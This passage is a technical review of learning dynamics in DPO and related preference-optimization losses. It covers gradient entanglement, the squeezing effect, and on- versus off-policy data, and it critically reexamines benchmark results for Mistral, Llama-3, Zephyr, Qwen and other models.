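The table works this out for $\rho=0.9$, with the chosen gradient's length and both weights set to 1.

| Ratio $R$ | $\rho R$ | Rate for chosen | Rate for rejected | Rate for margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.08 | −0.08 | −0.36 | +0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | +0.28 | +0.08 | +0.20 |

At a ratio of 1.2, both answers lose probability. At 1.0, the chosen answer gains and the rejected one loses. At 0.8, both gain, which the developer didn't want either. The margin grows in every row because under DPO its rate of growth is proportional to $\|g_c-g_r\|^2$, which can't be negative. It grows fastest in the 1.2 row, where the chosen answer loses probability.

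Since $\rho$ is at most 1, the chosen answer's probability can fall only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient, so similarity between the answers is not enough. An answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers often have larger gradients, which fits the long rejected answers among the pairs with high CHES scores. CHES has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer's probability to fall, with summed hidden states in place of gradients.

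As with CHES, the result for a pair depends on the model. The same pair could have $\rho R=1.08$ in one model and 0.9 in another, and the probability of the chosen answer would fall only in the first.

Like CHES, the condition describes only one pair at one moment. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but the runs used AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight separately, and this can change the overlap. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore use the equations to find the direction of change, not to predict exact trajectories.

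### The disentanglement band

Other losses can give the two answers different weights. Writing $r=d_c/d_r$ for the ratio of the weights, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected answer doesn't rise when

$$\rho R\ \le\ r\ \le\ \frac{R}{\rho}$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band. Both answers lose probability when $r$ is below the band and gain probability when $r$ is above it. With $\rho=0.9$ and $R=1.2$, the band runs from 1.08 to 1.33. DPO always has $r=1$, so in this case it falls just below the band.

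The band narrows as the gradients become more alike. Its upper edge is $1/\rho^2$ times its lower edge, which is a factor of 4 at $\rho=0.5$, 1.23 at $0.9$ and 1.02 at $0.99$. When two answers are nearly identical, even a well-chosen weight ratio could easily drift outside the band.

SimPO averages over tokens, so its weight ratio $r$ is $|y_r|/|y_c|$. If the rejected answer is 20% longer, $r$ is 1.2, which partly compensates for the larger gradient that a longer answer tends to have. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) adds a constant to the chosen answer's weight. This protects the chosen answer but can push the ratio above the band, so that the rejected answer's probability rises too.

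A loss called DIL-BCE sets each answer's weight from that answer's own change in log-probability since the start of training. Both weights start at 0.5. If both answers then lose 2 nats, the chosen answer's weight rises to 0.88 and the rejected answer's weight drops to 0.12, so training mostly pushes the chosen answer back up. DPO's shared weight would not change in this example, because it depends only on the margin, which is still zero.

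In the experiments, the band mostly predicted which way the log-probabilities moved. On Pythia-410M, DPO and IPO repeatedly dropped below the band, and both answers became less likely. CPO often reached or passed the upper edge, and both became more likely. But this agreement mainly checks the approximations, because the band is derived from the same equations as the changes it predicts.

The link to benchmark scores is weaker. On Pythia-2.8B, CPO and direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) had the two highest average scores of the nine losses, at 29.17 and 29.63, even though DDRO visibly left the band and CPO drifted towards or past its upper edge. Staying inside the band was evidently not necessary for good scores. Without scores for Pythia-2.8B before training, it isn't clear whether these two losses improved the model or just did less damage than the others.

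### Reward calibration

Reward calibration adjusts the weights during training to keep their ratio near the middle of the band. On a logarithmic scale, the middle is $r=R$, where the ratio can drift by the same factor in either direction before leaving the band. The method multiplies the chosen answer's weight by $\sqrt{R/r}$ and divides the rejected answer's weight by the same number.

For the DPO pair with $\rho=0.9$ and $R=1.2$, this number is about 1.10, so the chosen weight becomes 1.10 and the rejected weight 0.91. The chosen log-probability now rises at a rate of 0.11, instead of falling at 0.08 as it does under plain DPO. The rejected log-probability falls at 0.13 instead of 0.36, so the margin grows more slowly.

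Calculating full gradients for both answers would take a lot of compute, so Chen, Wu and colleagues estimate the gradients' lengths from the last trainable layers and smooth the estimates over time. Training Mistral took about 11.4 hours with the method and 11 hours without it.

Adding reward calibration to DPO raised Mistral's average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, but Qwen's only from 44.80 to 45.28. Pythia-2.8B's average over four benchmarks rose from 26.91 to 28.77. In a test of Pythia's open-ended answers, judged by DeepSeek V3.2, the calibrated DPO model had a win rate of 70.56% against the baseline.

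Almost all of Mistral's 12-point gain comes from avoiding the collapse. An appendix reports that Mistral averaged 36.13 before any preference training, and the calibrated model ended only 0.31 points above that. How strongly the gain supports the method therefore depends on whether plain DPO caused the collapse.

### Signs of a fault in the Mistral scores

The table includes four more benchmarks: BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), MuSR (questions about long stories), MATH (competition problems), and GSM8K (grade-school word problems).

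| Model and training | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MuSR | ARC | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 30.23 | 44.68 | 41.93 | 60.32 | 2.92 | 36.69 |
| Mistral, DPO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 41.53 | 22.70 | 2.93 | 37.60 |
| Mistral, DPO with calibration | 30.31 | 44.83 | 41.67 | 60.92 | 2.70 | 38.21 |
| Mistral, DDRO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 35.71 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, DPO | 44.32 | 55.74 | 42.06 | 67.49 | 24.47 | 34.72 |
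| Qwen, DDRO | 44.80 | 55.71 | 42.59 | 67.24 | 25.23 | 35.94 |

After DPO, Mistral still solved 37.60% of the GSM8K problems, slightly more than before. These problems require several steps of written working, which a model whose text had collapsed couldn't produce. A general loss of capability should also have lowered this score. It is hard to see how preference training could leave this ability intact but reduce the model's answers to school science questions to guesswork.

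DDRO and DPO had the same scores on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC, to two decimal places. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and two models answering independently at random would match this closely only about one time in a hundred. A match on all three benchmarks is far less likely. Both evaluations probably picked the same option every time, such as the first. This can happen when a model's output contains "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation, because the scoring program then has no valid probabilities to compare.

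DDRO could produce such values through the term $-\log(2-q)$ in its loss, where $q$ is the rejected answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The term is undefined once $q$ reaches 2, which happens when the answer's log-probability rises only 0.69 nats above its value under the reference model. For a 300-token answer, the average token's probability has to rise by only about 0.2%. The loss pushes $q$ down harder as it approaches 2, but a single update can still take it past the limit. One undefined value in the loss can then spread to every trainable weight. A model with undefined weights would score zero on MATH and GSM8K, as Mistral did after DDRO.

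The DPO loss has no such limit, since it is defined for every finite margin. Mistral's DPO scores also don't fit a model with undefined weights, because it did well on GSM8K and scored normally on MuSR. A general fault in how the evaluation reads log-probabilities also seems unlikely. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* lists MuSR alongside ARC and BBH as a benchmark scored this way, so the fault should have affected all three. The DPO row may combine scores from a working checkpoint with scores from a damaged one or from a failed evaluation session, but the published results can't confirm this.

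Another Mistral run in the same appendix makes a real collapse look even less likely. With two passes over the data instead of one, plain DPO averaged 36.84 and scored 30.39 on MMLU-Pro. Because the learning rate was constant, the first half of this run should have been much like the run that ended at chance. For the collapse to be real, Mistral would have had to lose most of its measured knowledge in the first pass and recover all of it in the second. Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest only that calibration may help more when training is unstable, and don't explain how a second pass could repair the model.

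Training with five other losses changed Mistral's average by no more than 0.3 points. One of them, TI-DPO, which averaged 36.20, gives more important tokens more weight but balances the chosen and rejected answers exactly as DPO does. This suggests that DPO's equal weighting of the two answers was not enough on its own to reduce Mistral to chance.

The training was also very light. AdamW typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so 2,000 updates at $3\times10^{-7}$ would move a weight by at most about 0.0006. Pythia-2.8B, also trained with QLoRA, had a learning rate more than 300 times higher. Small changes to many weights can have a large combined effect, but the near-identical scores after five other losses suggest that the effect was small here.

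Calibration fixed the one-pass DPO run and stabilized the chosen answer's log-probability on Mistral, which is evidence that gradient entanglement caused the failure. But a second run could also have avoided the failure by chance. The reported standard errors reflect the limited number of test questions and don't account for variation between training runs. The chosen answer's log-probability also drifted down on Qwen, though more mildly, without a comparable loss on the benchmarks.

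Even if the probability of Mistral's chosen answers fell sharply, the theory alone wouldn't explain the benchmark scores. It covers only the two answers in a preference pair, not answers to ARC questions. Some further mechanism would have to explain how that fall hurt performance on unrelated science questions.

There are no scores for Qwen before training, so its later scores can show only that it did not collapse. After DPO, Qwen scored eight times as high as Mistral on MATH but lower than Mistral on the much easier GSM8K. This suggests that the GSM8K scoring missed some of Qwen's correct answers, perhaps because of how they were formatted.

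Rescoring the saved Mistral checkpoint and counting how often it picked each option would show whether the collapse was real. Repeating the run with several random seeds would show whether it was typical. Without these checks, the gap between 22.70 and 67.49 is poor evidence that Mistral is more fragile than Qwen.

### DPO runs that worked on Mistral-7B

Chen, Wu and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It scored 30.14 on MMLU-Pro without calibration and 30.17 with it, so plain DPO did no visible harm on these data. The results table doesn't name the model, but of the four in the study, only Mistral fits the scores.

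Zephyr-7B is a more prominent counterexample. Its developers trained Mistral-7B with SFT on UltraChat conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, the source of the pairs in the run that ended at chance. *Zephyr* reports that the result was the best 7-billion-parameter chat model of its time and beat Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which a strong model grades the answers out of ten. The developers also varied the number of passes over the data in both stages, and the MT-Bench scores they plot range from 6.98 to 7.26.

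Using a Mistral model, even with UltraFeedback, is not enough to make DPO fail. Zephyr's SFT stage may have helped, but we can't conclude from Zephyr that SFT protects Mistral, because the Mistral runs without a reported SFT stage mostly kept their scores too. MT-Bench measures conversation, so a high score there doesn't rule out smaller losses on tests such as ARC and MMLU-Pro.

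## Training on answers another model wrote: Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2

The UltraFeedback pairs behind the Mistral and Qwen scores were off-policy for both models, meaning that other models wrote the answers. A model usually assigns lower probability to another model's answers than to its own, which changes what happens when training lowers the probability of one of those answers. This difference may also explain why some models learn more from their own answers. But Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2 each responded differently to on-policy and off-policy data. In most such comparisons, the less suitable data only reduced the gain and rarely made the model clearly worse.

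### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) asked where the probability goes when DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely. Their explanation starts from the softmax, which turns token scores into probabilities.

Suppose training takes one step of size $\eta$ to lower the log-probability of token $r$. If $p_i$ is the current probability of token $i$, the scores $s$ change by

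$$\Delta s_r=-\eta\,(1-p_r),\qquad \Delta s_i=\eta\,p_i\ \text{ for every other token}$$

Every other token's score rises in proportion to its probability, so the most likely tokens gain the most. With four tokens and a step of size 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a step against token 4 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
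| After a step against token 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

The step against token 4 raises token 1's probability by 0.10. Token 4's probability was only 0.01, so nearly all of that gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which training had not targeted. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. A second step against token 4 raises token 1's probability to 0.89. The same step against token 1 lowers its probability and raises those of the other three tokens, as a developer would want.

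Pushing down an unlikely token is worse for two reasons. The push on its score is close to the maximum (0.99, compared with 0.30 for token 1), even though its probability is already near zero. And the most likely token isn't pushed down, so it takes probability from all the others.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, the target always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. The squeeze tends to be stronger when the target is less likely and when a few tokens already hold most of the probability, as they usually do in a pretrained model.

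The squeeze does not occur at the first token where the two answers in a preference pair differ, because the model predicts both tokens from the same context and the $\eta\,p_i$ terms from the upward and downward pushes cancel. If token 3 is the chosen one and token 4 the rejected one, a combined step of size 1 raises token 3's probability from 0.09 to 0.21 and lowers token 1's to 0.61. The one-word tests by Razin and colleagues used only pushes of this kind, so something other than squeezing must explain the falls there. In longer answers, the contexts differ from the next token on, so the downward push on the rejected answer has no upward push to cancel it. Because all contexts share the same weights, part of the effect spreads to other answers.

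Answers that the model sampled itself consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, so lowering their probability is closer to the case in the last row of the table. Ren and Sutherland attribute the advantage of on-policy data to this. Even with fresh samples, though, lowering the probability of some tokens may be harmful. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new answers at every iteration, and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

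### Where the probability went in Pythia and Qwen1.5

To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's comparisons or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked texts not in the pairs, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of both answers, answers to other prompts and random strings of words.

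During DPO, the chosen and rejected answers and their rephrasings all became less likely. The rejected answer lost probability faster than its rephrasings, and the chosen answer lost it more slowly than its rephrasings, so the margin between the two answers kept growing.

The missing probability went to the model's own top choices. At each position in the chosen answer, Ren and Sutherland took the next token with the highest probability under the model, then added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight passes through the data, the total rose from −113 to −63. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90.

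This confirms that predictions become more peaked, but the measurement, like the margin, uses the dataset's tokens as context, so it doesn't show what the model writes by itself. Eight passes is also unusually many for preference training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that peaked predictions make repeated phrases easier to sample. They also found that more SFT before DPO made the falls steeper, which fits the theory, since SFT on the chosen answers concentrates probability on them.

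*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the same effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the update that lowers the rejected answer's probability can remain disproportionately large. A later section covers random wrong answers, which are an extreme case.

### SFT on both answers before DPO

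If the problem is that the rejected answer starts out unlikely, making it more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, followed by ordinary DPO. They compared the result with a model given SFT on only the chosen answers.

The extra SFT taught the model the rejected answers, which DPO would then train it to avoid, and before DPO it made the model slightly worse. The model won 47% of comparisons with the usual model, whether ChatGPT or Claude 3 was the judge. After four passes of DPO it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, and after six passes 67% and 54%. The model's top choices also dropped in probability when DPO began, because they now included the rejected answers. Other texts lost probability more slowly than they did without the extra SFT.

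The new recipe beat ordinary DPO with both judges, but by different margins. After two passes, its win rate was 65% with ChatGPT as the judge and only 52% with Claude. Both rates compare two trained models, so they don't show whether ordinary DPO made its model worse or just improved it less.

### Two rounds of training on three models

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of data on models with different training histories. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through SFT and RLHF. Their Zephyr checkpoint was Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, before any preference training. Phi-2 was a 2.7-billion-parameter base model that they trained with one pass of SFT on the same conversations.

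Each model went through two rounds of DPO with $\beta=0.01$. In each round, the pairs contained either UltraFeedback's answers or two answers sampled from the current checkpoint. Both kinds of pair used the same prompts, and the reward model PairRM labelled every pair, so differences in labelling can't explain the results.

The table shows gains in AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The ratio is the off-policy gain divided by the on-policy gain.

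| Model | Previous round | Score before | Off-policy gain | On-policy gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | none | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3 | off-policy | 27.73 | +0.10 | +12.84 | below 0.01 |
| Llama-3 | on-policy | 34.04 | +2.32 | +10.48 | 0.22 |
| Zephyr | none | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 | 2.27 |
| Zephyr | off-policy | 20.77 | +3.00 | +12.51 | 0.24 |
| Zephyr | on-policy | 13.70 | +8.52 | +5.46 | 1.56 |
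| Phi-2 | none | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 | none |
| Phi-2 | off-policy | 5.97 | +0.47 | −1.05 | none |
| Phi-2 | on-policy | 4.21 | +1.52 | +1.34 | 1.13 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own answers than from UltraFeedback's, about three times as much in the first round. Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback's answers, although its scores barely changed with either, staying between 4.21 and 6.44. With 805 test questions, some of that variation could be noise.

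In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from other models' answers (off-policy data) as from its own (on-policy data). After that round, its own answers were four times as useful as UltraFeedback's. Zephyr therefore reached 33.28 when off-policy data came first, but only 22.22 when on-policy data came first.

The squeezing effect should make unlikely rejected answers more harmful, but Zephyr and Phi-2 did better with the answers they were less likely to write. This weakens the case for the effect as a general explanation. It may still have occurred in those runs, but if so, the benefit of better or more varied examples outweighed it.

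### Does the two-stage explanation hold up?

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and benefits from diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write good answers and benefits from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved to the second after training on UltraFeedback.

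So far, the stage only restates the results, because it is inferred from which data worked better. Two further tests provide evidence that it also helps explain them.

The first experiment trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These were off-policy for Zephyr but better than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama answer to UltraFeedback's chosen answer 59% of the time. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.41 points from Llama's answers and 12.65 from UltraFeedback's. After a round on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.55 points from Llama's answers and 3.00 from another round on UltraFeedback. Llama's answers therefore helped less than UltraFeedback's in the first round and more in the second, as the two-stage account predicts.

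It is less clear whether diversity explains the first-round result. Sun and colleagues measure diversity as the average gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, which reflects how differently the model rates the two answers in a pair, not how varied the dataset is. Zephyr may simply have needed examples of fuller answers than it could yet write. The first round on UltraFeedback more than doubled the length of its answers, while training on Zephyr's own answers lengthened them by about half. A length-controlled score corrects for the extra words, but the extra content still raises it.

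In the second test, Sun and colleagues tried to predict a model's stage before training it. They sampled answers from the checkpoint, compared each with UltraFeedback's answers to the same prompt, and used PairRM to pick the better one. If the model's own answers win more than half of these comparisons, the model should be in the second stage and gain more from training on its own answers. (The formula printed for the score reverses this, but only this reading fits the algorithm and the results.) The check uses 2,000 prompts and takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of training.

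The score correctly predicted the DPO results for Llama-3, which scored between 0.62 and 0.69 at its three starting points, and for Phi-2, which scored between 0.23 and 0.25. It was also correct for Zephyr at the start (0.40) and after a round on UltraFeedback (0.66). The one wrong prediction came after Zephyr's round on its own answers, when Zephyr scored 0.58 but UltraFeedback's answers still gave the larger gain. The score was also right at all six starting points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which makes 14 correct predictions out of 15 for DPO.

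Sun and colleagues attribute the failed prediction to the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's in a separate evaluation. But PairRM had earlier preferred Zephyr's answers 58% of the time, so the predicted stage depends on which judge is used.

The score itself compares quality, so a simpler rule, "train on whichever answers are better", would make the same 14 correct predictions. The experiment with Llama's answers is the main evidence against that rule, but the experiment covers only one model.

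### Stronger and weaker authors

UltraFeedback mixes answers from strong and weak models. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used one strong model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for their off-policy pairs. They sampled five answers per prompt from either Qwen or the model being trained. They then kept the best and the worst of the five, as Meng and colleagues had done.

Their "Mistral-Base" is Mistral-7B after SFT, so it closely resembles Sun and colleagues' Zephyr checkpoint. It too gained more from another model's answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it gained slightly more from their own:

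| Training data | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen's answers | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Own answers | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Own answers with a Qwen opening | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, off-policy data gave Llama-3 95% of the on-policy gain in this experiment, compared with 33% in the first round of Sun and colleagues' experiment. Off-policy data evidently varies widely in value. Even among strong models, it matters which one writes the answers. When Athene-70B wrote them, Gemma-2 reached only 57.2 on AlpacaEval 2, though this was still well above its starting score.

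Wang and colleagues argue that quality and closeness to the model both matter, and they measure closeness with a consistency weight:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\sum_v\pi(v)^2}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the answer's next token, given the text before it. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point. In the four-token example, the denominator is 0.54, so token 1 scores 1.30 and token 4 scores 0.02. Llama-3's own answers had a weight of 1.01, and Qwen's answers had a weight of 0.60.

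Wang and colleagues tried to get both benefits with the method in the last row of the results table. Qwen writes the first two to eight tokens, and the model being trained continues from there. In one example, the model on its own had declined to give a specific event that the prompt asked for, but it wrote a detailed description when given the opening "A few years ago". The consistency weight for Llama-3 stayed at 0.89 while the reward went up. Some of the advantage could come from tuning, because they searched for good settings for this method but used published settings for the purely on-policy runs.

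In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used answers from a weaker model instead. They trained EuroLLM-9B-Instruct with LoRA on its own answers in seven European languages, and then on answers from the smaller aya-3B, which had lower benchmark scores in all seven. They conclude that on-policy data drives the gains.

When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on all languages together, its own answers helped only slightly more on average than aya's. Across the seven languages, its scores rose by an average of 0.4 points with its own answers and 0.2 with aya's. The changes in individual languages ranged from −1.3 to +1.2 points with its own answers and from −0.7 to +1.7 with aya's, which gave the better result in Danish and Italian. Aya is also the weaker model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of their quality.

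Under SFT, it mattered much more which model had written the answers. When EuroLLM was trained to reproduce its own best answers, its scores changed by between −2.7 and +5.0 points. When it was trained to reproduce the best answers of aya, a weaker model, it lost between 3.4 and 10.3 points in every language. By contrast, using DPO to compare aya's answers with each other did almost no harm. The learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO, which probably explains part of the gap between the two methods, but not the gap between training on EuroLLM's answers and training on aya's.

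### Answers that the data do not cover

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed with their three-answer example that a preference loss can leave answers outside the data uncontrolled. Sun and colleagues prove that DPO can reach the ideal solution of the RLHF objective only with infinitely many preference pairs.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) base their account of DPO's weaknesses on this gap in *3D-Properties*. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, degradation of training into merely suppressing rejected answers, and dispersion of probability to answers outside the data.

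Yan and colleagues demonstrate all three on a small network that chooses among ten answers to each of four prompts. In the data, four of the ten appear as chosen answers, four appear as rejected ones, and two never appear. At first, training raises the probability of the chosen answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. Later the chosen answers decline too, and the two unseen answers gain. The effect is mild when the chosen and rejected answers all start at a probability of 0.12, which represents on-policy data. To represent off-policy data, they start answers at 0.02. If all eight start there, the two unseen answers have a combined probability of 0.84 before training begins.

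DPO's gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are equal in size, which weakens part of Yan and colleagues' mathematical argument. They show that as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen answer vanishes. But training changes the model's scores, and a given change in score moves a smaller probability less, which offsets the growing derivative. Their own token-level analysis also finds gradients of similar size. Their remedy, a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected answer, made little difference on mathematics, raising Baichuan2-33B's score on problems from the MATH benchmark from 29.9% to 30.1%.

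The point about coverage still holds despite this objection. Yan and colleagues expect the lost probability to scatter at random over unseen answers, whereas the squeezing effect moves it to the answer that is already most likely under the model. With off-policy pairs, that answer will often not have been compared with any other. Strengthening it does no harm and may even help if it is good, but if it is bad, training strengthens it without any sign of trouble in the loss. The same pairs would therefore affect models differently, depending on what each model tended to write before training. On-policy pairs don't cover everything either, but they compare answers the model is likely to write.

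### Cases of real damage

Yan and colleagues also trained two real models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on the same mathematics pairs. The chosen answers came from the 33B model or the dataset's reference solutions, and the rejected answers came from the 33B model or Qwen1.5-7B. GPT-4 graded the results on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test set from outside the training data. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks.

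| Chosen / rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| 33B / 33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Reference / 33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| 33B / Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Reference / Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

After training on pairs built from reference solutions and Qwen's answers, the 13B model lost nearly half its score on MATH and 7 points on SuperCLUE. The 33B model's scores did not fall after training on the same pairs. Before training, the 13B model assigned these answers a lower log-probability than the 33B model did, about −1.7 nats per token compared with −1.2. This fits the squeezing effect, although there was only one run per model.

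Other results in the table fit this explanation badly. The 33B model's largest loss, 7 points on SuperCLUE, came when it had written the rejected answers itself, which should be the safest case. The 13B model did best with answers from the 33B model, which Yan and colleagues treat as on-policy for both because the two models shared their training data. But the average token in those answers had a probability of about 0.40 under the 13B model and 0.70 under the 33B model, so they were not on-policy for the 13B model.

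A drop in the likelihood of the chosen answers doesn't explain the damage to the 13B model either. In its worst run, their average log-probability rose from −1.75 to −1.66 nats per token, and in its best run it fell slightly. Yan and colleagues point instead to how fast the rejected answers become less likely, and that drop was slowest in the best run. But the log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 0.12 nats per token in the worst run and by 0.31 in a less harmful run, where the chosen answers were reference solutions and the rejected ones came from the 33B model.

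Two runs with other loss functions damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had gained so much from its own answers under DPO. In one, Wang and colleagues used WPO, which weights each pair by its consistency with the model, and added one Qwen answer to four of the model's own. Llama-3's Arena-Hard score fell from 21.2 to 16.4, although its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 22.6 to 36.1. The same recipe raised Gemma-2's Arena-Hard score from 41.1 to 59.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 is prone to forgetting under WPO. The data also mattered, because WPO on answers whose openings Qwen wrote raised Llama-3's Arena-Hard score from 21.2 to 26.7.

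The larger fall came in Sun and colleagues' experiments with SLiC-HF, a loss that stops pushing two answers apart once the chosen one leads by a set amount. A first round on UltraFeedback raised Llama-3 from 24.59 to 28.88 on AlpacaEval 2, but a second round on its own answers lowered it to 12.66. The same sequence of data raised Llama-3 to 40.57 with DPO, and raised Zephyr from 8.12 to 25.32 with SLiC-HF. Squeezing is an unlikely cause, because Ren and Sutherland list SLiC among the methods that limit it and the damage came from on-policy data. Sun and colleagues call the result model collapse, but a win rate doesn't show whether the model repeated tokens or wrote fluent answers that the judge liked less.

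## One sweep of β across Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

Pollanen kept one training recipe fixed and varied $\beta$ on three 7-billion-parameter base models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Mistral's logic score was positive only near $\beta=0.01$, and its sign could change with the random seed. Llama 2's logic score stayed negative, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly with $\beta$.

Each run trained a fresh copy of the model for 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step, or 800 pairs in all. The runs used LoRA with rank 8, the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. Pollanen tried 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. He does not name the preference dataset.

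To measure skills, Pollanen used 14 short test items (probes). Three tested logic, three arithmetic, four output format (such as valid JSON) and two sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims), while the last two tested negated questions. A probe's score compares the log-probabilities per token of a correct and an incorrect answer, and is positive if the model favours the correct one. A skill's score is the average of its probes' scores.

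### Mistral's logic score

The table shows nine of the 13 Mistral runs, with the DPO margin at the end of training as Pollanen reports it.

| $\beta$ | Logic | Format | Negation | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | +4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | −0.13 | +5.12 | 3.8 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | +3.75 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | +3.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | +3.83 | 5.0 |
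| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 | +3.66 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 | +3.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | −1.17 | +3.17 | 5.0 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | +2.02 | 8.3 |

Pollanen compares the change near $\beta=0.01$ to a phase transition, like water freezing. Part of the evidence is that the margin's average jump from one training step to the next shrank by 37% between $\beta=0.008$ and $\beta=0.009$.

The logic scores can be explained without such a sharp change. At $\beta=0.006$, five seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.13. All the scores from 0.008 to 0.020 lie between −0.06 and +0.16, so variation between seeds could alone explain the changes of sign. The lower scores at both ends of the sweep are harder to explain as noise, but they fit a gradual rise and fall as well as they fit a narrow range of $\beta$ with higher scores.

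The sign of the average is also a poor guide to which questions Mistral got right. At $\beta=0.01$ it scored −0.62 on one syllogism, +2.38 on another and −1.62 on a question about ordering. Across the sweep, its score was always positive on the second syllogism, positive only at $\beta=0.001$ on the first, and never positive on the ordering question. Mistral therefore favoured two correct answers out of three at $\beta=0.001$, where its average was −0.65, and only one at every other value, including those with a positive average.

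Pollanen also reports that Mistral's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems peaked at $\beta=0.02$ while its logic score was "strongly negative". But the logic score there was only −0.02, which is very weak evidence that reasoning got worse while GSM8K accuracy improved.

### Comparing the three models

At $\beta=0.01$, the three models scored as follows.

| Model | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Sycophancy | Negation |
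|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +0.04 | +2.75 | −0.90 | +1.25 | +3.66 |
| Llama 2 | −0.95 | +1.62 | −1.98 | +1.71 | +1.58 |
| Qwen 1.5 | +1.08 | +3.00 | −0.70 | +3.01 | +0.42 |

Pollanen gives no scores for the models before DPO, so these differences may have existed already. Llama 2, for example, could have been bad at the logic probes all along. Its logic score was negative in all nine combinations of three learning rates, from $10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$, and three values of $\beta$.

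The variation between seeds is better evidence that the models respond differently, because it doesn't depend on where each model started. At $\beta=0.006$, the variance of Mistral's score was 27 times Llama 2's for logic and 2,259 times for sycophancy. Mistral's single-run scores are therefore unreliable. At $\beta=0.01$, its sycophancy score was +1.25 in the main sweep but averaged −0.75 over five seeds in a later test.

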